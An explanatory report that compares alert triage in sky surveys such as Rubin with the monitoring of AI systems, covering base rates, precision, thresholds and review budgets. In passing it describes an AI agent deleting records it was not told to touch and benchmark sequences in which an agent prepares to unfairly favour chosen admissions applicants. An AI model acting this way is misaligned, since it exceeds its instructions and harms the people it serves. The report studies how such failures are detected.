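# Triage of rare events in alert streams: what astronomical surveys suggest for monitoring AI systems

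## How sky surveys and AI providers produce and sort alerts

Alert triage is the sorting of a large stream of automated notices so that a small number of people or instruments can attend to the few that matter. Banks and computer-security teams do it, as do astronomers, who work on an unusually large scale because survey telescopes photograph wide stretches of sky night after night and software reports every apparent change. Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT face a similar job. Their limited staff has to find the few conversations, among millions, in which a person is planning violence or the AI system itself has gone wrong.

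In astronomy, an alert is an automated notice that something in a survey image has changed since a reference image was taken. Its counterpart in AI monitoring is a flag, which automatically marks a message, conversation or account as possibly harmful.

### From an image to an alert

Most wide-field surveys find changes by image subtraction. Software lines up a new image of a patch of sky with a reference image of the same patch, then subtracts the reference from the new image. Stars and galaxies that have not changed cancel out. A star that has brightened leaves a bright spot in the difference image, and one that has faded leaves a dark spot.

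The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a US-funded telescope in Chile with a 3,200-megapixel camera, builds its reference images, called templates, by combining its earlier pictures of the same area in the same colour band. According to the observatory, the telescope captures a new region every 40 seconds, the data travel to a computing centre in California, and a public alert follows within two minutes.

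The software needs a rule for how strong a leftover spot must be before it counts. The usual cut is 5 sigma, where sigma is the typical size of the random noise in the difference image, so a spot counts only if it stands at least five times that far above or below zero. Pure noise swings that far about once in 1.7 million tries. That sounds safe, but a Rubin image has 3.2 billion pixels, and if each pixel were a separate try, chance alone would produce some 1,800 detections per image. (The true number is much lower, since a star's image spreads over several pixels and the software looks for spots of that size.)

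Artefacts are probably a bigger problem than random noise. Astronomers call a detection an artefact, or bogus, when it looks convincing but has nothing new in the sky behind it. A slightly misaligned subtraction, a glint from a satellite or a cosmic ray striking the detector can each produce one. In *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*, Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2026) examined a labelled sample of Rubin detections and found that almost 60% of the artefacts coincided with stars in the Gaia satellite's catalogue, mainly because the subtraction had worked poorly there.

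Rubin removes part of this debris before any astronomer sees it. A small neural network processes the images of each detection and produces a real-bogus score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the detection is to be astrophysical. Since late February 2026 the observatory has sent no alert for detections that score below 0.5, up from an earlier cutoff of 0.1. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues say the cutoff exists because the volume of detections was straining a database, and they expect to lower it again as the model improves.

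The survey sends out an alert packet for each surviving detection. Rubin Observatory's *Alert packets* (2026) lists the contents: an identifier, the measurements of the detection, the record of the object at that position (or the orbit, if it is a known asteroid), associated measurements from the past 12 months, and three small cutouts showing the new image, the template and the difference. An astronomer can judge a good deal from the packet alone, because the cutouts often show whether the subtraction failed and the past measurements show whether the star flares regularly. Anyone may read the packets as soon as they appear.

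### How many alerts there are

The Zwicky Transient Facility, an older survey in California, issues between 100,000 and 1,000,000 alerts a night, according to *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025). The Rubin Observatory issued 800,000 on its first public night, 24 February 2026, and expects the number to rise to as many as seven million. Its processing system is designed for up to 10,000 alerts per image and 10 million a night, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

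Rubin is nowhere near those numbers yet. Its ten-year survey formally began on 29 June 2026, but the alert stream cannot run at full scale this year because the observatory is still building the templates it subtracts from new images, according to Cerati (2026), *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data*. After a large expansion in May, the templates covered 1,444 square degrees in the best-covered colour band and 25 in the worst, out of about 41,000 in the whole sky, according to Rubin Observatory's *Observations*.

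Singh, Jurić and Ivezić (2026) give the most useful recent count in *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects*. They downloaded the unfiltered stream for twelve nights between the end of June and the end of October and got 3,789,349 alerts, a little over 300,000 a night. That rate is within the Zwicky facility's range and about a twentieth of what Rubin expects later.

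The latest figures are even smaller, for an unrelated reason. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports 23,301 good detections from 17 processed images, after a cooling repair had kept the telescope shut for eleven nights. Only those 17 of the week's 234 science images went through alert processing, probably because 210 of the 234 were in the colour band with the poorest template coverage in May.

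### From the survey to a telescope

Astronomers rarely read a survey's raw alert stream. They use a broker, a service that adds information to the alerts, filters them and passes them on. Seven brokers take Rubin's alerts, and two other services work downstream of them. The central tool is the alert filter, which Rubin Observatory's *Alerts and brokers* defines as a set of rules that an alert packet either passes or fails. For example, a user might set a filter for everything brighter than a given magnitude that Rubin discovered less than six days ago.

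On the first public night, the British broker Lasair matched all 800,000 alerts against astronomical catalogues, gave them a first classification and made them available to users, who write their own filters. Rubin UK's *Lasair ingests 800,000 Rubin alerts as public alerts stream begins* (2026) reports "dozens of new supernovae" from that night. If dozens means between 40 and 80, that is one new supernova for every 10,000 to 20,000 alerts.

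Alerts that pass a filter become candidates, which researchers look through by eye, a step they call scanning. They then request follow-up for the best ones. In this report, follow-up means the scarce and costly next step after an alert or a flag. For a suspected supernova, it is usually a spectrum, which another telescope takes by spreading the object's light into its colours to show what kind of explosion it was. Rehemtulla and colleagues do not expect the supply of spectra to keep pace with discoveries, so the share of new objects that get one will fall steeply.

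The whole chain can run quickly. *GOATS* (2026), a paper on software for the Gemini telescopes, describes a trial on 19 and 20 February 2026, just before the public launch. Rubin produced about one million alerts on the first night and two million on the second, though these totals are not directly comparable with later ones because the looser 0.1 cut was still in force. The team's filter kept point-like sources with a real-bogus score above 0.9 and also took into account how much their brightness had changed. The team picked its first target within 7 minutes of the alert packet's timestamp, triggered a Gemini observation of it within 21 minutes, and had triggered all the planned observations of it within 34.

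### From a conversation to an investigation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, deals mainly with violence. It outlines a process that runs from automated detection through human review to a deeper investigation of a few cases.

Detection covers both what users write and how they behave. OpenAI names four kinds of tool, among others that it leaves unnamed:

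- Classifiers are models that sort text or images into categories, usually with a score, much as Rubin's network scores its cutouts.
- Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, which makes them suited to judging a passage against a written policy.
- Hash matching compares a compact digital fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of files already known to be prohibited.
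- Blocklists are lists of items, such as particular terms or addresses, that trigger a response on sight.

Astronomical brokers do something similar to hash matching when they compare every alert with catalogues of known objects. But astronomers often use these catalogues to exclude known objects, for example when searching for supernovae, whereas hash matching is meant to find known items.

When OpenAI's automated tools flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They do this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. Reviewers may find a policy breach or signs that the user may commit violence, pass the case on for more detailed human review, dismiss it, or lower its priority. If a breach warrants a ban, OpenAI disables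 the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

A small subset of cases, those with indicators of serious real-world harm, goes on to a more in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk and can lead to a police report. This investigation is the closest equivalent in the chain to telescope time.

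Unlike astronomical surveys, AI providers have no template to compare new data against. When a survey subtracts its template from a new image, unchanged stars cancel out and only changes remain. A conversation has no earlier version to subtract, so the detector has to assess what the words mean. The closest substitute is the user's history, which gives some of the same context as the 12 months of past measurements in an alert packet. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern.

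Rubin and OpenAI also divide the work differently. Rubin publishes all its alerts, and brokers and hundreds of separate research groups select from them with their own filters. OpenAI detects, filters and does most of the follow-up internally, with good reason, because the material is private. Its account gives no figures for any stage, so outsiders can't work out from it how many conversations its systems flag or how many of those flags turn out to be correct.

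OpenAI's outline covers users who might plan an attack, harass someone or try to get around the safeguards, as well as users in acute distress, who are not misusing anything. An AI provider also has to look for failures by the AI system itself. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy a database and the agent deletes records that nobody told it to touch. The user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim, so banning the account would make no sense. The useful follow-up is for an engineer to find out why it happened, particularly since many other customers use the same model and it may make the same mistake again.

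Some cases involve both user misuse and model failure. If a user tricks a model into giving instructions for a weapon, there is a person to investigate and a model that failed to refuse. The distinction matters for the comparison with astronomy because the two problems have different causes and remedies and, quite likely, very different rates.

### Artefacts and ordinary events

This sorting involves two separate jobs, and treating them as one makes the comparison between telescopes and AI providers misleading.

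One job is to reject artefacts by deciding whether anything happened in the sky at all. The answer is the same for every astronomer, and the three cutouts are usually enough to decide. Rehemtulla and colleagues cite classifiers with better than 99% accuracy and remark that one could call the problem solved, although each new survey still needs a lot of labelling and training. Calling it solved may be a little generous for Rubin's early months. Before Rubin updated its model in July, the developer of Lasair's own filter wrote in Lasair's *r0b* that the observatory's score was very useful for first cuts but did not give a clean enough stream for finding supernovae and similar events.

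The other task is to choose the few real events that deserve telescope time. The choice depends on what the astronomers are looking for. Those looking for supernovae treat asteroids as clutter, while Singh and colleagues, who are looking for asteroids, discard variable stars.

Most real alerts come from variable stars and asteroids behaving normally, though the exact mix is hard to determine. In the twelve nights Singh and colleagues studied, about 8% of alerts matched known Solar System objects. Another 36% came from positions where Rubin had already recorded a source, often a variable star, a flaring galaxy centre or a recurring artefact. The remaining 57% or so were at new positions and presumably include uncatalogued asteroids, new explosions and many artefacts. Singh and colleagues then applied strict quality cuts to everything except the known Solar System objects, and only 291,177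 of about 3.5 million detections passed. The cuts also remove real sources that have faded, so not all the rejected detections are artefacts.

Both jobs have counterparts in AI monitoring. A false flag corresponds to an artefact. For example, a novelist asks ChatGPT to sharpen a scene in which a man explains how he will kill his brother, and a classifier flags it as a threat. A reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and closes the case. A correct flag on a minor violation corresponds to the ordinary variable star. For example, a user has the model write an abusive message to a former colleague, which breaks OpenAI's policy against harassment. This is much less serious than a user working out when a particular person leaves the house and where to buy ammunition, so a team that can investigate only a few cases in depth will not pursue it.

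Apparent failures by the AI system divide in the same way. A monitor may flag an agent for deleting files that the user had asked it to delete. Or the agent may really have exceeded its instructions, but only by reformatting a document.

OpenAI says its reviewers can dismiss or deprioritise a case "as low risk or non-violative", which combines the two judgements. If a case is non-violative, the detector was wrong, but a low-risk case may be a correct detection that can wait. A company that records both under one heading will find it hard to tell whether it needs a better classifier or more investigators.

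The novelist is an imperfect match for a bogus detection because the novelist's flag comes from a real text, which the system recorded correctly but misinterpreted, while a bogus detection corresponds to nothing in the sky. Three small images are often enough to identify a failed subtraction, but to clear the novelist, a person or model has to read the context and judge what the writer meant. I therefore expect the step that astronomers come close to calling solved to remain one of the harder ones for AI providers.

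### Precision, recall and the threshold

Anyone who runs a detector needs a few measures of how well it works, and Singh and colleagues' asteroid data give a convenient example. All the objects in it are real and already have catalogued orbits, so the right answers are available and artefacts do not muddy the count. The sample has 64,938 tracks, each made up of one object's detections on a single night. Of these, 81 belong to near-Earth objects, whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The authors' classifier, pneo, had to pick those out from position, motion and brightness alone. With a flag on every track to which it gave a probability of at least 0.1, the counts were these:

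| | Near-Earth objects | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 17 | 73 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 64,840 | 64,865 |
| Total | 81 | 64,857 | 64,938 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are of the kind sought, here 81 of 64,938, or about one in 800. Recall, which astronomers call completeness, is the share of the items sought that the detector flags, here 56 of 81, or 69%. Precision, which they call purity, is the share of flagged items that are of the kind sought, here 56 of 73, or 77%. The false-positive rate is the share of all other items that the detector flags, here 17 of 64,857, or about 0.03%.

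The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item, in this case 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 leaves 47 near-Earth objects and only 4 others on the list, which increases precision to 92% but reduces recall to 58%. The classifier is the same in both cases, and which list is better depends on whether wasting an observation or missing an asteroid is worse.

All of these figures depend on what is being searched for. Rubin requires 90% completeness and 95% purity in rejecting artefacts, measured on detections slightly above the 5-sigma cut. "Pure" here means only that the detections are real. A stream could meet that standard and still contain almost nothing that a given astronomer wants. Similarly, nearly all of an AI provider's flags could be genuine policy breaches, even if very few of them involved dangerous people.

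Singh and colleagues also ran the same tracks through digest2, the program astronomers now use to pick out possible near-Earth objects. At its standard threshold, it found 57 of the 81, one more than pneo, and wrongly flagged 69 other objects. More than half of the objects it flagged were therefore false positives, even though its false-positive rate was only about 0.1%.

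## How rarity sets the false-alarm load and the threshold

Most of the objects Digest2 listed as near-Earth asteroids were something else, because the data held about 800 other objects for every near-Earth one. With so many other objects, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them can easily produce more false alarms than correct detections. The imbalance is probably far greater in AI monitoring.

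### From the base rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Out of the whole stream, a detector correctly flags a share equal to the base rate times the recall. It also wrongly flags a share equal to the harmless part of the stream times the false-positive rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

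An illustrative classifier misses 1.7% of real items and wrongly flags 1.7% of the rest. If one item in ten is real, then out of 1,000 items it flags about 98 of the 100 real ones and about 15 of the other 900, so its precision is about 87%. The error rates and the one-in-ten mix come from astronomers' work on rejecting artefacts.

If the same classifier screens 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful (one in 100,000), it still catches about 98 of them. But it also flags 1.7% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or about 170,000, so precision falls to 0.06%. Only one flag in about 1,730 is correct, and a reviewer who opened 100 flags a day would need more than 17 working days, on average, to find a harmful conversation.

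The same calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false-positive rate)

The prior odds are the odds before the flag, and they come from the base rate. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a harmful item is to be flagged than a harmless one. For the example classifier, it is 0.983/0.017, or about 58. With prior odds of 1 to 9, a flag raises the odds to 58 to 9, which is again a probability of 87%. With prior odds of 1 to 99,999, a flag raises them to 58 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,730.

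This form separates the detector's quality from the rarity of the target. Perfect recall would raise the likelihood ratio only from 58 to 59, whereas halving the false-positive rate would double it. The asteroid classifiers pneo and digest2 had almost the same recall, but pneo's false-positive rate was about a quarter of digest2's, so its likelihood ratio was about 2,600, compared with 660 for digest2. With prior odds of roughly 1 to 800, most of the objects on pneo's list were correctly flagged, while most of those on digest2's list were false alarms.

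For a flag in the conversation example to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000.

### The argument in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this argument into computer security. Intrusion detection software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted break-ins a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records a day contain traces of an attempt, a base rate of one in 50,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

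If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for only one harmless item in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are genuine. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even with perfect recall. Axelsson therefore concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise an intrusion.

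Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 gives the officer about 100 false alarms a day. One person might have time to check them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop trusting the alarms before there were too many to check, and that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The evidence for this came from research on industrial control rooms, since nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

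Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be genuine. A few came close to the requirement, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Rarity also makes the absence of an alarm seem more reassuring than it should. In Axelsson's installation, almost every item without an alarm is harmless, but that is mostly because almost every item is harmless to begin with. Likewise, an AI provider could truthfully report that 99.999% of its unflagged conversations were harmless, but in the example above this would be true even if its classifier flagged nothing.

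Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data while intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast. The same would happen to an AI provider if most of its growth came from harmless use. Axelsson also acknowledged that the assumed probabilities were subjective and called for real measurements. AI companies have since published a few such measurements for conversations.

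### How rare harmful interactions are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% seemed to have a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and these groups overlap.

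OpenAI made these estimates by applying written definitions of each problem to real traffic. It calls the analysis initial and warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It does not give a sample size or its detector's error rates.

The error rates also matter because false alarms can distort estimates of how common a rare event is. Even if nobody was ill, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would give a rate of 0.01%, the same share of messages in which OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI makes a similar point by comparing its task with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Axelsson had already calculated that if a test for such a disease is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

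Even a small share of users can be many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the October 2025 shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a delusion about a government plot or present invented information as fact.

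The measurement used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Judged by human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human's.

Rating a conversation one level off is a minor error for most purposes, but it could greatly distort the count of severe cases. The technology news site The Decoder reports that milder forms turned up in one conversation in 50 to 70. If the model mistakenly rated one in twenty of those as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.07% to 0.1%, about as high as the reported figure. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published agreement figure doesn't rule it out.

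The table lists some of these estimates, along with the precision that a classifier with the example's 1.7% error rates would achieve on each problem.

| Sign or pattern | Unit | Share | Precision of the example classifier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% | 3.9% | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | 0.6% | OpenAI |
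| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | Users active in a week | 0.15% | 8% | OpenAI |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (explicit or implicit signs) | Messages | 0.05% | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% | 8% | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment | Messages | 0.03% | 1.7% | OpenAI |
| Severe user vulnerability | Conversations | about 0.3% | 16% | Sharma and colleagues |
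| Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% | 4.2% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe action distortion potential (the user hands over many decisions) | Conversations | about 0.017% | 1% | The Decoder |

The rate can also vary widely between parts of the stream, which an average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A monitor limited to relationships and lifestyle conversations would start with much better prior odds but would miss any cases elsewhere.

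None of these estimates covers people who plan violence. Sharma and colleagues' screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The worked example's rate of one in 100,000 is therefore a guess at how rare the worst misuse might be.

Enforcement statistics don't supply the missing base rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The page does not give the number of conversations or accounts the reports came from. Several reports may concern one person, and the count excludes anything OpenAI's systems missed.

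### Messages, conversations and accounts

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message. A user counts if any message that week shows the signs, and most of that person's other messages may be about recipes or homework. (For suicide the two figures are not directly comparable, because the one for messages also includes implicit signs.)

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose the example classifier checks each message separately and a company flags every account with at least one flagged message. If errors were independent, a harmless user who sends 40 messages a week would have about a 50% chance of being flagged that week, since each message has a 0.983 chance of passing and 0.983^40 is about 0.5. In practice the errors would cluster, with a crime novelist getting dozens of flags and most people none, so the true share of flagged accounts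 would be lower. A per-message false-positive rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many accounts reviewers will have to open.

Astronomers can also count either detections or sources. A supernova that stays bright for two months produces a new alert each time the survey photographs it and finds it changed from the reference image, so supernovae as a whole account for a larger share of alerts than newly discovered ones. The estimate of one new supernova per 10,000 to 20,000 alerts on Rubin's first public night covers only the newly discovered ones.

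The base rate depends on what is counted as one event. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and listed it as an open problem. In the imagined installation, two intrusions a day are very rare among log records, but if the unit is a day, the base rate is 100%. A detector that raised one alarm every morning would then have perfect precision and recall but provide no useful information.

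It probably makes sense to measure the base rate and false-positive rate per case that a reviewer opens. For OpenAI, a case can be a conversation or an account, so it would need separate rates for each.

### Two evaluations at lower base rates

Researchers often test AI monitors on sets in which about half the examples are harmful, which makes precision look very good. Two 2026 evaluations recalculated precision for lower base rates.

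*PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains paired sequences of an AI agent's actions, some of which end in unethical behaviour. In one example, an agent handling university admissions revises the scoring criteria and discusses applicants' fit with particular faculty members. With these steps the agent is preparing to favour chosen candidates, though each step looks reasonable by itself. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict how the sequence ends.

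The researchers then asked how precise each monitor would be if 8% of sequences were unethical. A detector that correctly classified 90% of ethical sequences and 90% of unethical ones would have a precision of only 44%. The researchers required a precision of at least 70% and no more than 25% of unethical sequences missed. They call these requirements lenient, but none of the models in their main comparison met both. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical sequences, but its precision was 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most advanced model the team had access to, raised no false alarms but missed 31%. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B came closest to passing, with a precision of 89% and 27% of unethical sequences missed.

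That failure is narrower than "none passed" suggests, and GPT-5.4 did meet both requirements on the academic sequences. The 8% rate is a bigger problem. It comes from earlier datasets of what people asked chatbots, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that malicious user requests are only a stand-in for misbehaviour by an agent. An 8% rate must also include a lot of minor misuse, the equivalent of ordinary variable stars. We can infer little from these results about a monitor that has to find something a thousand times rarer.

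In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. The test set has 2,332 synthetic cases, about half of them harmful. Many of the harmless ones are designed to resemble harm, such as a bank's real fraud warning or friends joking about a bet. In English, the service caught 85% to 94% of the harmful cases, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged 0% to 4.3% of the harmless ones.

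For social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up money, passwords or access), precision was 96% on the balanced set. At the same error rates, precision would fall to 18% if 1% of messages were harmful, and to about 0.02% if one in 100,000 were. Tuzhykov's estimates of precision at the 1% rate range from 18% to 36% across the three categories with any false positives.

The other three categories had no false positives, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, about four flags in five would be wrong when 1% of messages are harmful. Tuzhykov considers the results pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases were so hard, and recommends that each platform measure false positives on its own messages. The vendor had engaged the company that paid for the study, though Tuzhykov reports that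 the design and conclusions were not the vendor's.

By a common rule of thumb, if a detector makes no false flags in *n* harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. GPT-5.4 made no false flags on *PreAct-Bench*, but the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical sequences, so the model's true rate could still be 0.3%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, that would mean more than 400 false flags for every correct one.

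### Working backwards from the review budget

A company can also start from the number of cases its reviewers can handle. Suppose the team in the conversation example can review 1,000 cases a day and wants 90 of the 100 harmful conversations to be among them. That leaves room for 910 false flags among 9,999,900 harmless conversations, so the false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. The example classifier's rate is nearly 190 times that limit.

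Precision would still be only 9%, so reviewers would close ten false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable, because a stream can be useful at low precision as long as the total number of alerts fits the review budget and reviewers keep paying attention.

Keeping the 1.7% classifier looks unworkable. At 30 seconds a flag, reviewing 170,000 flags a day would take nearly 180 people working eight hours each. If the team instead reviewed 1,000 flags a day at random, it would find about one harmful conversation every two days.

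To lower the false-positive rate, the company raises the threshold and accepts lower recall. A threshold that gives 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.009% may not exist, since it would require a likelihood ratio of about 9,900. That depends on how well the classifier separates real events from false alarms among the highest scores, where even a large test set may contain few examples. A single classifier may not achieve this, but several filters in a row can if they don't all make the same mistakes.

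A false-positive rate this low is easier to check than to achieve. By the 3/*n* rule, about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false flags would show that the rate is below 0.009%, and a large provider handles that many in minutes. When harm is this rare, almost every flag in live traffic is false, so the share of conversations flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Recall is much harder to measure in live traffic.

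The threshold also has to change with the volume of traffic. If the company grew to 20 million conversations a day with the same reviewers and the same 100 harmful cases, the permitted false-positive rate would halve.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A review budget fixes how many cases people see. To decide whether the budget is the right size, the company has to compare how bad a miss is with how bad a false alarm is.

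Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, works through such a comparison for a customer-service system in which a language model drafts replies and sometimes addresses one to the wrong person. Munigety assumes that an error costs $50 if it reaches the customer, that a false alarm costs $0.42 (30 seconds of a senior employee's time), and that 2% of drafts are wrong. The expected cost per draft is then

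error rate × (1 − recall) × $50 + (1 − error rate) × false-positive rate × $0.42

With no monitor, this comes to $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. With the best monitor and threshold tested in Munigety, it came to $8.96. The test used template sentences and GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and the costs are assumptions, so the method carries over better than the dollar figures, which don't show how much a real company could save.

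The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single item. Write *p* for the probability that the item is harmful, C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Leaving the item alone costs *p* × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With Munigety's costs, the threshold is 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%. It is worth checking a draft that has one chance in 120 of being wrong. (The formula charges nothing for reviewing a flag that turns out to be correct, but adding $0.42 for that would hardly change the result.)

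In Munigety's scenario, 2% of drafts are wrong, so the average draft is already above that threshold. Checking every draft would cost about $412 per 1,000 drafts, less than half the cost of checking none. The monitor is valuable mainly because it saves reviewers time.

At a base rate of one in 100,000, the conclusion reverses. With the same costs, missing all 100 harmful conversations would cost $5,000 a day, while the classifier's false alarms would cost about $71,000. The company would do better to switch the classifier off, or at least review only the highest-scoring flags, because the average flag has a 0.06% chance of being right, well below the 0.8% threshold for review.

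A misaddressed reply costs $50, but if a missed case costs more than about $730, reviewing all 170,000 flags is worthwhile. If it costs $1 million, which is low for a death, the threshold falls below one in two million. That is well below the base rate, so under the rule the company would review all 10 million conversations, flagged or not.

When more items exceed the cost threshold than reviewers can handle, the company should rank them by probability and review from the top until the budget runs out. If some harms are much worse than others, it should rank by probability times the cost of a miss. Astronomers are nearly always in this position, because the number of spectra they can take is fixed long before the night's alerts arrive. The cost threshold still helps a company decide whether to hire. If the last case reviewed each day has a 2% chance of being harmful and the threshold is 0.8%,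 more reviewers would pay for themselves. When fewer items exceed the threshold than the team could review, the team should review only those items and will have time to spare.

The $0.42 also covers only a reviewer's time. Unlike a wasted telescope observation, a false alarm can seriously harm the person flagged if it leads to a wrongful ban or a visit from the police. Those steps therefore need a much higher probability than a first review does.

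### Why the score has to be a probability

Any score that is higher for conversations more likely to be harmful is enough to rank them. The cost rule compares the score with a ratio of costs, so it also needs the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequencies. For example, about 0.8% of the conversations with a score of 0.008 must be harmful.

A classifier can be well calibrated on its training data and still badly overestimate the probability of harm in a live stream, where harm is rarer. Suppose one in ten conversations in the training set was harmful, so the prior odds of harm were 1 to 9. In that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence in the conversation multiplied the prior odds by 81. In a stream where the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, the same evidence gives odds of 81 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.08%. That is only a tenth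 of the 0.8% threshold. A conversation would need a score of about 0.989 to reach the threshold.

This correction takes one line of arithmetic, but it assumes that the training set and the live stream differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless examples. It also requires a reasonable estimate of the live base rate. If harm is ten times rarer than the company believes, every corrected probability near the threshold will be about ten times too high.

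## Training the first classifier and finding its labels

Correcting a score for the base rate helps only if the classifier has learnt the right distinction. It learns from examples, each a detection or a conversation that somebody has to label with the correct answer. Astronomers have had good networks for years but still have trouble with labels.

### From measured features to images

Bailey and colleagues introduced the first real-bogus classifiers in 2007 for the Nearby Supernova Factory project, according to *Real-bogus classification for the Zwicky Transient Facility using deep learning* (Duev, Mahabal and colleagues, 2019). Researchers chose which features to measure, such as a detection's brightness and shape, and an algorithm learnt from labelled examples which combinations of values were typical of real sources.

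Bloom and colleagues (2012) and Brink and colleagues (2013) built such classifiers for the Palomar Transient Factory, the Zwicky facility's predecessor, and Goldstein and colleagues (2015) did so for the Dark Energy Survey. The usual algorithm was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features (is the spot wider than a star?), and the score is roughly the share of trees that end in "real". Labels were already a concern. Brink and colleagues found their classifier could tolerate wrong labels on almost 10% of training examples. Goldstein and colleagues used artificial supernovae, added to survey images, as their examples of "real".

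A random forest can use only the features its designers thought to measure, while a convolutional neural network takes the image cutouts themselves as input. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across each image, and training adjusts those numbers until the network's output separates the real examples from the bogus ones.

### How braai works

Duev and colleagues built a network of this kind, braai, for the Zwicky facility, which had previously used a random forest. For each detection, braai takes the usual three cutouts (new image, reference and difference), each 63 by 63 pixels and about a sixtieth of a degree across. The software rescales each cutout separately, then stacks the three as a colour photograph stacks red, green and blue.

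The stack then passes through a small network with six trainable layers. The first four layers apply filters (16 each in the first two, 32 each in the next two), and the last two combine the results into a single number between 0 and 1. Duev and colleagues also tried networks with 18 and 50 layers and saw no improvement.

The team had 32,640 labelled examples, about 55% real and 45% bogus. Most of the real ones came from a system in which astronomers had already vetted candidates for follow-up. Many of the bogus ones dated from the start of the survey, when the team was collecting typical artefacts for the random forest. The team trained on 81% of the examples, used 9% to decide when to stop training and kept 10% for testing. During training, the software flipped images at random, because an object's orientation doesn't affect whether it is real. A full training run took about 20 minutes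 on one graphics processor.

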